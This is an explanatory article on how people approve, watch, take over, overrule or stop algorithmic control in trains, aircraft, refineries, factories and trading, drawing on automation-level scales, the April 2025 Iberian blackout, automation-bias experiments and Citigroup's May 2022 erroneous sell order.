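# People in the control of algorithmic decisions: trains, aircraft, refineries, factories and trading

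## What a decision loop is and what people do in it

Algorithms carry out much of the routine control of trains, aircraft, oil refineries, factories and financial markets. They hold speeds and temperatures steady, keep vehicles apart, schedule machines, and buy and sell shares. People still work as drivers, pilots, control-room operators and trading supervisors, but much of their work is now approving, watching and occasionally correcting what the algorithms do, rather than making each adjustment by hand. Public debate about this arrangement tends to focus on the phrase "human in the loop", which takes the word "loop" from control engineering.

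A feedback loop measures some quantity, compares it with a wanted value, acts to shrink the difference, and then measures again. Take a water tank with an open drain at the bottom and a motorised valve on the inlet (the numbers here are invented). The wanted level, which engineers call the set-point, is 5 metres. A sensor reads the level and a controller sets the inflow, in cubic metres per minute, by a simple rule:

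inflow = 1 + 2 × (5 − level)

The level stays at 5 metres while the drain lets out 1 cubic metre per minute. When someone opens a second drain, the outflow rises to 1.2 cubic metres per minute and the level drops. The bracket in the formula turns positive, so the valve opens wider and the fall slows. The level settles at 4.9 metres, where inflow equals outflow again. If the tank's floor covers 10 square metres, the level gets about 95% of the way there in 15 minutes. The controller has kept the tank from emptying without anyone touching it, but the level remains 10 centimetres low. Many industrial controllers close this gap by adding a term that keeps growing for as long as any error persists. Delay is the usual problem, because a late sensor reading keeps the valve wide open after the level has recovered, and the level can start to swing up and down.

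A decision loop is the same cycle described more generally. A system measures a state, chooses an action, carries it out and measures the result. A formula, a trained model or a person can choose the action. A "decision" can therefore be very small. According to the Atlantic Council's *A World Run on Algorithms* (2013), the algorithms in power plants make thousands of decisions per second. By that count, people gave up nearly all the decisions in a power plant long ago. Few would want to go back to adjusting the valves themselves, and who makes those adjustments matters less than who chose the 5 metres.

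### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to establish the term "supervisory control" for setting the goals and limits of automation that runs a process moment by moment. The person in charge of the tank picks the set-point, perhaps adds alarms at 4.5 and 5.5 metres, and lets the automation operate the valve. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning what the automation should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience.

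That gives two loops, one inside the other. The controller runs the inner loop continuously. The person runs the outer one, maybe checking the tank twice a shift and raising the set-point when the equipment downstream needs a bigger reserve. Engineers can automate the outer loop too. In many refineries, an optimising program calculates the set-points for a large number of inner controllers, and the operator runs a third loop, setting the limits within which the program may search. Saying that a person is "in the loop" at such a plant is therefore not very informative without specifying which loop.

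Control theory, the mathematics of these loops, also shaped the study of the people who work with them. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) lists it among the main ideas in the field's history, along with levels of automation, a way of grading how much of a task the machine does.

### In, on and out of the loop

In another invented example, an optimising program in a refinery calculates that a furnace heating crude oil should run at 354°C instead of 350°C. This change can reach the furnace in three ways.

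With a human in the loop, the action does not happen until a person approves it. The program displays the new set-point, and the furnace stays at 350 until the operator presses a button. With a human on the loop, the program changes the set-point by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The operator sees a notice and can put the old value back. With the human out of the loop, no person can affect the action in the time it takes. A furnace warms up over minutes, so a refinery operator would normally be out of the loop only because the designer provided no notice on the screen or no way to reverse the change. In a trading system, speed alone can keep people from intervening.

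The arrangements differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond, for example because they have gone to answer the phone. If the operator is in the loop, the system needs their approval, so the furnace setting stays where it was. If the operator is on the loop, the system makes the change unless they stop it. If the operator is out of the loop, the system acts the same way whether or not anyone is at the desk.

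Everyday usage is looser than this. Tech Brew (2021) defines a human in the loop as someone with full control over starting and stopping the system, and credits the Pentagon with popularising "on the loop" for people further removed from the decision. Gear Technology's *On the Loop*, written for manufacturers, also mentions starting and stopping, but separates the two terms by whether the system needs a person's approval before it acts. An operator who has a stop button but no approval step could therefore be "in the loop" by the first definition and "on the loop" by the second. The approval test seems more useful because it establishes whether the system acts when the person does nothing.

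### Levels of automation

Three categories are coarse. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten steps from full manual control to full machine control. In the form that became standard, it runs roughly like this:

1. The person does everything without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
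4. It suggests a single one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only what its own program selects for reporting.
10. It chooses and acts without any reference to the person.

Nothing happens without the person up to step 5, so these steps count as "in the loop". Steps 6 and 7 are "on the loop" if the person has time to veto or undo the action. From step 8 onwards the person gradually drops out of the loop, because someone who never hears of an action has little chance of reversing it.

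The scale became popular, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken it more seriously than he expected. Its weakness is that it has only one dimension, so the machine can gain control only if the person loses the same amount, and a task with several parts gets a single grade.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with the second problem by splitting the task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each function gets its own rating, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper's premise was that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination from them, so designers need a principled way to choose which functions to automate and how far.

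Two imaginary refineries show the difference this makes. In the first, sensors collect the readings, a model forecasts the quality of the product, the program suggests a furnace temperature of 354°C, and the operator types it in. Automation is high for acquiring and analysing, middling for choosing, and low for acting. In the second, a technician draws a sample, tests it by hand and enters the result in the computer, and the program then resets the furnace by itself. Automation there is low for acquiring and analysing and high for acting. A single grade for either plant would average these ratings and hide where the staff could miss a mistake, which is what one most wants to know. The operator in the first plant has the final say over the furnace but relies on readings that nobody checked by hand, while the technician in the second tests the product directly but has no say over the furnace.

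The 2000 paper judges a proposed design first by how it affects people's mental workload and awareness of the situation, and by whether it makes them complacent or erodes their skills. It then considers how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a bad outcome.

### The claim that people will remain partners

A popular view is that people will remain co-partners in decision loops even as algorithms take over these sectors. Technology executives reassure the public with a version of this view. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), summarised their message as being that there "will — and must — always be" humans in the loop, although who those humans are and what the loop is remained unsettled.

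People were describing humans and machines as partners before the current wave of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Code-Dependent*, a collection of expert replies gathered in 2016, David Krieger of the Institute for Communication & Leadership predicted that "Humans and non-humans will become partners". He added that the network would be the actor that learns and decides, so a human could be a partner in his sense without having the power to veto a decision. Two years later, in a reply published in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018), Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, called human-machine "collaboration" an "ungranted assumption", because using the term already gives the machine a form of identity, perhaps even personhood.

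The closest figure on whether experts expect people to keep control comes from *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), a canvassing that Pew and Elon University ran in the summer of 2022. Anderson and Rainie asked whether, by 2035, smart machines, bots and AI systems would be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 respondents, 56% expected that they would not and 44% that they would.

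Those percentages are weak evidence here. The respondents were not a random sample, and Pew calls the exercise nonscientific. The question was also about people's own lives, and the replies focus on search engines, voice assistants and recurring bills. Someone could be among the 56% because of recommendation feeds and still expect every refinery to keep its operators.

A newer canvassing, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), comes closer to industry. Anderson and Rainie collected replies from 386 experts between December 2025 and February 2026, and told them to bear in mind manufacturing, transportation and finance, among many other fields. The headline number is again 56%, by coincidence. It combines the 19% who expected AI to "influence, guide or control" nearly all human activity and decisions with the 37% who said most, according to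 Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*. But the question groups influence with control, which is at the opposite end of the ten-step scale, so the answers don't distinguish a program that lists options for an operator from one that ignores the operator.

*The Future of Human Agency*, Pew Research Center's report on its 2022 canvassing, includes an essay by Raymond Perrault, who directed the AI Center at the research institute SRI International for almost three decades. He argued that human control matters more when the system is more likely to be wrong and when a bad decision would have worse consequences. By this rule, recommender systems can run by themselves, but medical diagnosis and weapons need a person in ultimate control.

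The rule assumes that the person will catch the machine's errors without adding too many of their own. An anonymous engineer in Pew Research Center's 2016 collection took the opposite view about trains, where the stakes are very high. The engineer saw no reason for trains to collide head-on or speed around curves if they had a properly designed intelligent system, and said automation could do good where human judgment is a hindrance. High stakes are therefore a reason to choose whichever controller makes fewer serious mistakes, whether that is the person or the machine.

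Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future offered a prediction more than a recommendation. He noted that machines can act far faster than people, as in algorithmic trading. Where moving first brings an overwhelming advantage, he expected a continued bias toward letting AI take charge, and probably less human guidance over time. His argument is persuasive for markets but seems weaker for a refinery, where physics limits how fast the furnace heats up and changing a set-point a millisecond sooner gives no advantage over competitors.

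Perrault and Cascio can both be right, because people may be most needed in some of the places where competition is pushing them out. The executives' "will — and must" combines a prediction with a claim about what is needed.

The claim that people will remain is a forecast about who will be present. Staffing figures are relevant evidence, and an empty control room would count against it. The forecast could easily come true for reasons unrelated to safety, such as habit, union agreements or laws that require human oversight.

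Whether people should remain in the loop is a judgment about both results and responsibility. Judging the results requires comparing the algorithm working with a person to the algorithm working alone. Counting the people who remain does not provide this comparison.

*People who remain will have real control* is a claim about what they can do. The operator has to notice the problem, understand it, and have the authority and skill to act, all within the time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. Cascio thought that in the most common situation in 2035, people would wrongly believe they were in control because they could choose freely from a menu that the system had already shortened. That is step 3 of the scale, well toward the "human" end. He added that the loss may be minor if people can still do something off the menu. In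 her reply to Anderson and Rainie, Heather Roff, a researcher on military technology, pointed to human-factors studies which find that people become lazy about staying vigilant over technology. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the better question was which humans are in control, and whether they understand the systems they operate. In the refinery, that might be the engineer who wrote the program's limits last year, and only barely the operator on shift tonight.

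### Five jobs

The word "partner" describes the person's job too vaguely to test any of this. In practice, an organisation that keeps a person in or near a loop gives them one or more of five jobs. The furnace can illustrate all five.

- Approving: the operator accepts or rejects 354°C before anything changes.
- Watching: the program changes the set-point by itself, and the operator looks out for signs that something is wrong.
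- Taking over: the program or a sensor fails, and the operator has to run the furnace by hand, possibly at short notice and after months without practice, a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.
- Overruling: everything appears to be working, but the operator believes that 348°C is right and the program's figure is 354, so somebody must have settled in advance whose number wins.
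- Stopping: the operator shuts the process down, which helps only if there is a safe state to leave it in. A furnace can go cold and a train can stand still on the track, but an aircraft at cruising height has to keep flying until it can land.

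## How fast the loops run in trains, aircraft, refineries, factories and markets

All five jobs take time, and the loops that people are supposed to approve, watch or stop run at very different speeds. A factory's motor controller corrects a robot arm's movement thousands of times a second, while a refinery's planners choose their crude oil weeks ahead. Most automated sites run several of these loops in layers. The times below are typical orders of magnitude, and individual installations differ.

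| Sector | Fast inner loops | Slower loops that people supervise | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | Automatic protection: several checks a second | Automatic driving: about a second; traffic management: minutes | Timetables: months |
| Aircraft | Fly-by-wire: tens of corrections a second | Autopilot: seconds; flight management: minutes to hours | Routes and fuel: hours |
| Refineries | Basic controllers and safety trips: about a second or less | Model predictive control: about a minute; real-time optimisation: hours | Crude purchases and production: weeks |
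| Factories | Motion control: thousands of corrections a second | Cell control: milliseconds per step, up to minutes per part | Scheduling: hours to weeks |
| Trading | Order placement and order checks: microseconds to milliseconds | Strategy: seconds to days | Capital and risk limits: days to months |

### What each layer does

On a railway, automatic train protection receives the distance to the next point where the train must slow down or stop. It calculates the highest speed from which the train can still brake in time, and applies the brakes if the train goes faster. Automatic train operation drives the train, choosing when to accelerate, coast and brake. Traffic management software covers the whole line. When one train runs four minutes late, it predicts which trains will now meet at a junction and suggests or sets a new order, and a controller handles the difficult cases.

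Railways grade their trains by how much of this they automate:

- Grade 0: a driver drives by sight, without automatic protection, as on many tramways.
- Grade 1: a driver drives, and automatic protection brakes if the train goes too fast.
- Grade 2: software drives from station to station. A driver in the cab starts the train, usually works the doors and takes over when something fails.
- Grade 3: nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant on board can deal with doors and emergencies.
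- Grade 4: the train runs without any staff on board, as on driverless metros.

People in a control centre still supervise a grade 4 line. The grades describe who is needed on the train, so someone reading "unattended" could easily overlook the outer loops.

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. On most Airbus airliners, pulling the stick back normally sets a target for the vertical load on the aircraft. The computers work out how far to move the elevators and keep correcting for gusts. So even a pilot flying by hand is setting targets for an inner loop. The autopilot can set those targets instead, to hold a height or a heading, and the flight management system gives the autopilot a route and speeds for the whole flight. Pilots spend much of their time entering and checking that plan.

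A refinery has hundreds or thousands of basic controllers like the one on the water tank. Above them, model predictive control uses a model of how temperatures, pressures and product quality will respond over the next hour or so. It searches for the series of adjustments that brings the forecast closest to the targets without breaking a limit, makes only the first adjustment, then takes new readings and searches again. The model helps because turning up a furnace also affects the equipment downstream, and separate controllers for each valve would react only after that effect appeared. Real-time optimisation calculates the targets that would earn the most at current prices. Safety trips are separate from these control systems and usually have their own sensors and valves. If a furnace passes a fixed limit, the trip cuts off the fuel regardless of the set-point.

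In a factory, motion control keeps a robot arm on its path, and a cell controller coordinates the arm with the conveyor and clamps so that the robot doesn't weld before the clamp has closed. Scheduling software assigns orders to machines, and planners change the schedule when material arrives late. Somebody will probably notice a bad schedule before the end of the shift it wastes, but a fault in motion control can break a tool before anyone can react.

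Trading has similar layers but no heavy equipment at the bottom to slow them down. One program decides what to buy or sell, and another splits the trade into small orders and picks the moment and price for each. Automatic checks compare every order with limits on size, price and the firm's total exposure. Traders and risk managers choose the strategies and limits but can't inspect each order.

The railway's emergency braking, the refinery's automatic shutdown and the trading firm's order check are all fast loops. People influence them mainly by setting their limits in advance.

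### The time-budget test

A person acts within the time budget if:

time to detect + diagnose + decide + act + time for the process to respond < time to harm

The time the process itself takes to respond is easy to forget. A train travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), with brakes that slow it at 1 m/s², takes about 22 seconds to stop. It covers about 247 metres in that time, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. A driver who takes 2 seconds to see an obstacle and apply the brakes adds 44 metres.

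If a fallen tree lies 300 metres ahead, the train needs 247 of those metres to brake. The driver must react within the remaining 53 metres, which the train covers in 2.4 seconds at full speed, although it would take 13.5 seconds to reach the tree without braking. A driver who reacts in 2 seconds stops about 9 metres short of the tree, and one who needs 3 seconds hits it at about 19 km/h.

At 160 km/h a train needs nearly a kilometre to brake, four times as far as at 80 km/h and often further than the driver can see. Railways therefore warn drivers earlier, through signals or a display in the cab. The signalling system can detect a train or a closed section of track ahead, but generally not a tree on the line.

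A hypothetical trading algorithm fails the test more badly. It malfunctions and sends 1,000 unwanted orders a second. If its supervisor takes a minute to understand the problem, it will have sent 60,000. If the firm can absorb 5,000, the time budget is five seconds. A supervisor might just meet that by halting everything at the first alarm and diagnosing the problem afterwards. An automatic limit of 2,000 orders would stop the algorithm after two seconds without human action.

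An operator has more time to correct a furnace. If its temperature rises by 2°C a minute and damage begins 40°C above the set-point, the operator has 20 minutes, minus the few minutes the furnace takes to respond to a fuel cut.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Electricity grids have the same kind of layers, and one recent failure is documented almost second by second. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. The accompanying slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describe the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

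An alternating-current grid carries both power that does useful work and "reactive power", which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid. Some power stations automatically adjust how much they absorb, but Spain's operators switched the reactors by hand.

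In the half hour before the collapse, the operators had time to detect two episodes of swinging power and voltage, choose a response and see it work. The episodes lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Control rooms in Spain and France reduced Spanish exports, reconnected lines and changed how the direct-current link between the two countries operated. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 lines were reconnected. In the estimates it presents, damping, a measure of how quickly such swings die away, rose from near zero to about 6% in the first episode and about 4% in the second.

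The American research institute EPRI was more critical in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). It estimated damping at or below 1% around the swings and concluded from their recurrence that operators had treated the symptoms without removing the cause. The two sets of estimates don't necessarily conflict, because damping can be low during a swing and recover minutes later, but EPRI's point about the recurrence is fair. Neither side is neutral. Iberdrola and Endesa, which run power plants in Spain, paid for the review, and the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blames certain generators for failing to absorb reactive power as the rules required.

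The operators' measures against the swings also raised the voltage. They had reconnected lines and reduced exports, which left more lines lightly loaded. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage was low during the swings, and by 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, ENTSO-E reported. The voltage was below 420 kilovolts at the time and looked normal.

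EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage control that morning. In one ten-minute stretch, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. Programs that calculate the consequences of such changes tend to run every five to fifteen minutes, so an operator can switch equipment faster than the tools can assess the result. Even in the slower phase, when operators had time to act, they lacked some of the information they needed to diagnose the problem. According to pv magazine, they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

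The final phase went as follows:

- 12:32:00 to 12:32:48: large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. They ran at a fixed ratio of useful to reactive power, so they also absorbed less reactive power, by roughly 100 megavars (the unit for it) on the calculation of Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*.
- 12:32:57: overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of absorption.
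- 12:33:16: plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnected.
- 12:33:17 to 12:33:18: plants in several provinces disconnected, removing another 928 megawatts.
- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- 12:33:21 to 12:33:24: the remaining links to France disconnected and the system collapsed.

Each disconnection removed some absorption, which raised the voltage at other plants and made further disconnections more likely. This feedback loop amplified the rise in voltage, as if the valve on the water tank opened wider when the tank was too full. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish why most of the later plants disconnected, though it found some protection settings below the required voltage.

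The loss of step came 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection. According to the final report, as cited by Albustami and Taha, manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and only the automatic voltage control of generators, direct-current links and similar fast devices could have limited the voltage rise. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reprints a chapter of the report. That was too short to count as a voltage violation under the European classification, which requires more than 30 seconds.

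The minute before Granada is harder to classify. Voltage was rising and much of the reactor capacity was unused, but ENTSO-E concluded that switching it in manually would have taken too long. Starting another power station was slower still. *Spain's Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control*, a news account from June 2025, reports that controllers asked a thermal plant at 12:26 to start up and help with the voltage, but the earliest it could connect was 14:00.

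Speed alone would not have been enough either. Automatic systems disconnected customers as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Disconnecting customers doesn't lower excessive voltage and can raise it further.

People had more influence earlier, when they set the margins and had hours or years to decide. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, according to Power Magazine. The day's schedule also included the fewest voltage-controlling units of any day in 2025, by EPRI's account, and nobody replaced one that had become unavailable the night before.

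The panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors and wider use of generators that respond to voltage. France already automates about half of its comparable equipment. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica insisted that it "did not fail". It had argued earlier that reactors cannot make up for missing dynamic control by generators. Either remedy gives the inner loops more of the work of controlling voltage, and the disagreement is largely about whose equipment should have been doing that work.

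### Learned controllers and AI agents

Engineers wrote the rules or models behind most of the controllers described so far. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from data. A training program adjusts the numbers in, say, a neural network until its actions score well on past records or in a simulator. The finished controller can respond in milliseconds, so the loop can run at the same speed as before. Diagnosis may take longer, however. Anyone with the tank's formula can work out why the valve is letting in 1.2 cubic metres a minute, but there is no comparably simple way to explain an action computed from thousands of learned numbers.

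The other difficulty is unfamiliar conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems in infrastructure may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically in situations unlike any in their training. Their argument is conceptual, and they tested no controllers. But the Iberian cascade was the first of its kind in Europe, so a controller trained only on European records would not have encountered one. Simulation can fill some of that gap. Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism on a model grid, and their screening method, which uses equations for the network and its relays, flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time the relays take to act. However, someone must first think to simulate the right failure, which is easier after it has happened.

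Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching the human role to the task. People would have no routine part in balancing a grid within milliseconds, but they would supervise steady operation, approve each step in restoring service, and set the goals and limits in a crisis. The blackout mostly fits this scheme. Nobody could have approved actions during the cascade, whereas restoring Spain's transmission grid took until about 4 the next morning, and operators had to work around several failed restarts. But "crisis" is too broad a category, because this crisis began with seconds in which human strategy could make no difference.

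The same paper cites international guidance on placing conventional safety functions around equipment under AI control. A refinery could let a learned controller choose the furnace temperature and keep the ordinary automatic shutdown in place. This limits the damage from a bad choice as long as the shutdown works. It helps less when many protective devices interact, as they did in Spain.

An AI agent is usually a language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. It may need seconds or minutes to choose an action, far too slow for motion control or automatic train protection. It fits better in the outer loops, where it would change set-points, reschedule machines or revise a trading strategy, which are jobs people still do. If an agent in a refinery changed 20 set-points a minute, an operator watching it would have three seconds to consider each, even though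 the furnace itself would allow many minutes.

There is little evidence on how many such systems were in service by late 2026. Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, wrote early that year that organisations were starting to move AI from supporting roles into the control loop. His article for Dragos, *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), mentions "some early deployments" of agents making decisions in places such as battery, solar and wind farms and the mining industry, but gives no site names or figures. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial systems, so Lee has a commercial reason to stress the trend. His account makes it plausible that early deployments exist but doesn't show that they are common.

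Some operators have announced learned controllers, including ENEOS Materials in Japan, which uses one at a chemical plant. Adoption is probably further along in trading, where firms have used machine learning for years to forecast prices and place orders, though they seldom publish the details. Driverless metros are poor evidence of AI control because their protection and driving systems mostly follow conventional rules written by engineers.

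## Approving a decision before it takes effect

In principle, a person who approves decisions has more power than one who watches the system or takes over from it. How much of that power they can use depends on ordinary details of their screen and shift.

When the refinery program proposes 354°C for the furnace, the operator's screen shows the old and new set-points, a forecast of the product's quality and an estimate of the extra profit. All of this comes from the program and its sensors, so if a sensor reads five degrees low, the proposal and the forecast will both be wrong. To catch the mistake, the operator needs independent evidence, such as a second thermometer or a laboratory test of that morning's product, and time to look at it.

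Refusing also has to be reasonably easy. Pressing "approve" takes a second and needs no explanation, and nobody asks about it later if all goes well. An operator who refuses may have to type a reason, phone the planning engineer, and answer for the lost profit if the program was right.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that catching errors depends on similar conditions: the errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify them, and the available interventions must work. They warn that oversight can introduce errors of its own, and that it creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

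Time is the condition that managers can most easily check in advance. In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, a program sends an operator 600 recommendations, which leaves 48 seconds for each, or 36 if other duties take two hours. If a proper check against independent evidence takes three minutes, an operator with no other duties could check 160 recommendations and would have to decide the other 440 at a glance, though the log could still show 600 human approvals. If 12 of the 600 were bad and the operator didn't know which, the 160 checks would include about three of them on average.

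### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or warnings without checking other evidence. It can cause a pilot to shut down a healthy engine because a computer reported a fire, which is a commission error, or to overlook a real fire because the computer gave no warning, which is an omission error.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The participants were 80 undergraduates fulfilling a course requirement, not flight crews, according to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what is evidently the same experiment.

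Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. They faced 100 of these events over eight trials, each a little longer than eight minutes. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

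| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 without an announcement | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

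Over the whole session in the 1999 study, the students with the aid came out about five correct responses ahead of those without it, because it helped them with the ordinary events. The paper's abstract reports that the students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Whether the overall gain outweighs those failures depends on how serious each error is. The score gives a missed map marker the same weight as a badly wrong action, though any airline would treat the wrong action as worse.

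The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they estimated that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, and they underrated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. They still followed its wrong instructions, so telling people to be sceptical of a machine may do little to make them check it.

Skitka told Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) that people like to take shortcuts. The article also mentions social loafing, people's habit of making less effort on a shared task, which seems to extend to sharing with a computer. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) caution against blaming every missed event on complacency, since people using an alerting tool are making complicated decisions under uncertainty. When a person has a continuous joystick task and an aid that catches 94% of events, checking the gauges less often is arguably a sensible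 use of attention, though it makes the person less likely to catch the other 6%.

Professional pilots have made commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. During preparation, the pilots were reminded that they had five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

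Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested whether it would help to hold pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits accountable. It had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern by searching the results afterwards, and it may only mean that conscientious pilots both check more and feel more responsible. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so an approver's own recollection is poor evidence that they checked anything.

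Adding a second person is a common safeguard, but in another experiment Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged. This may be because a trained person can question a wrong instruction but has no cue to look for an event the system didn't announce.

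### The Citigroup order of May 2022

A person can also propose the action, with a computer checking it before the person confirms. This arrangement failed at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened almost click by click.

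A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for working out the basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the basket's value. Each unit was worth about US$7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 orders to sell shares worth a total of US$444 billion.

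The trader did check the size. Several fields on the screen displayed the correct total, but the trader looked only at one that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, and the system had substituted −1. The trader expected to see 58 million, and the field read −58,000,000.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings. It displayed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all meant going through 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which the trader could override. The order had exceeded a soft limit of US$100 million on the whole basket, but the warning for that limit was at the bottom of the list. Because market data was missing, it reported only that the basket's value could not be found.

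The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the override without scrolling down. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders started to arrive in the trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two screens. Reading 711 lines at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes.

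| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created it by mistake | 349 | 444 |
| Hard blocks stopped these at entry | 58 | 248 |
| Trading system rejected these (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | 7 |
| Automatic controls suspended these after selling began | 242 | 163 |
| These stayed open until the trader cancelled | 42 | 24.6 |

The trading algorithm limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day instead of sending them all to the market at once. It had still sold US$1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost US$48 million.

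At 09:07 the trader found the error in a separate risk system, which showed a short position (shares sold but not owned) of US$800 million, and growing, instead of a holding of about US$1.1 billion. None of the staff monitoring the trades had raised the alarm. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Software at a third desk had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that desk emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

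Neither regulator established why this trader clicked through, but an earlier incident suggests warning fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because most of them don't matter. In November 2020, another trader on the desk closed a pop-up from the same system and missed a real problem. That trader indicated that the pop-up appeared often because of data and price-limit issues. In the same year, Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. The bank could have checked its own records to see whether traders routinely dismissed the warnings.

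The FCA fined Citigroup's London business £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, in both cases after a 30% discount for settling.

### Good advice that nobody uses

People can also reject advice that they should have taken. A refinery operator can do this without explicitly refusing anything, by leaving an optimising program in manual or tightening its limits until it can barely change the set-points. The plant keeps running safely and no alarm sounds. If the program would have earned an extra US$500 an hour (again an invented figure), a 30-day month in manual costs US$360,000, and the loss appears only when someone compares the month with what the program would have done.

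An operator may have a good reason for working in manual. A sensor that the program relies on could be faulty, or the model could predate a change of equipment. A manager can see from the hours spent in manual that people are not using the program, but not whether they are right.

In Skitka's experiment, students without the aid gave about 11 fewer correct responses than students with it on the 88 events where it worked properly. This difference gives some idea of how much accuracy operators lose if they avoid commission errors by learning to distrust everything on the screen.

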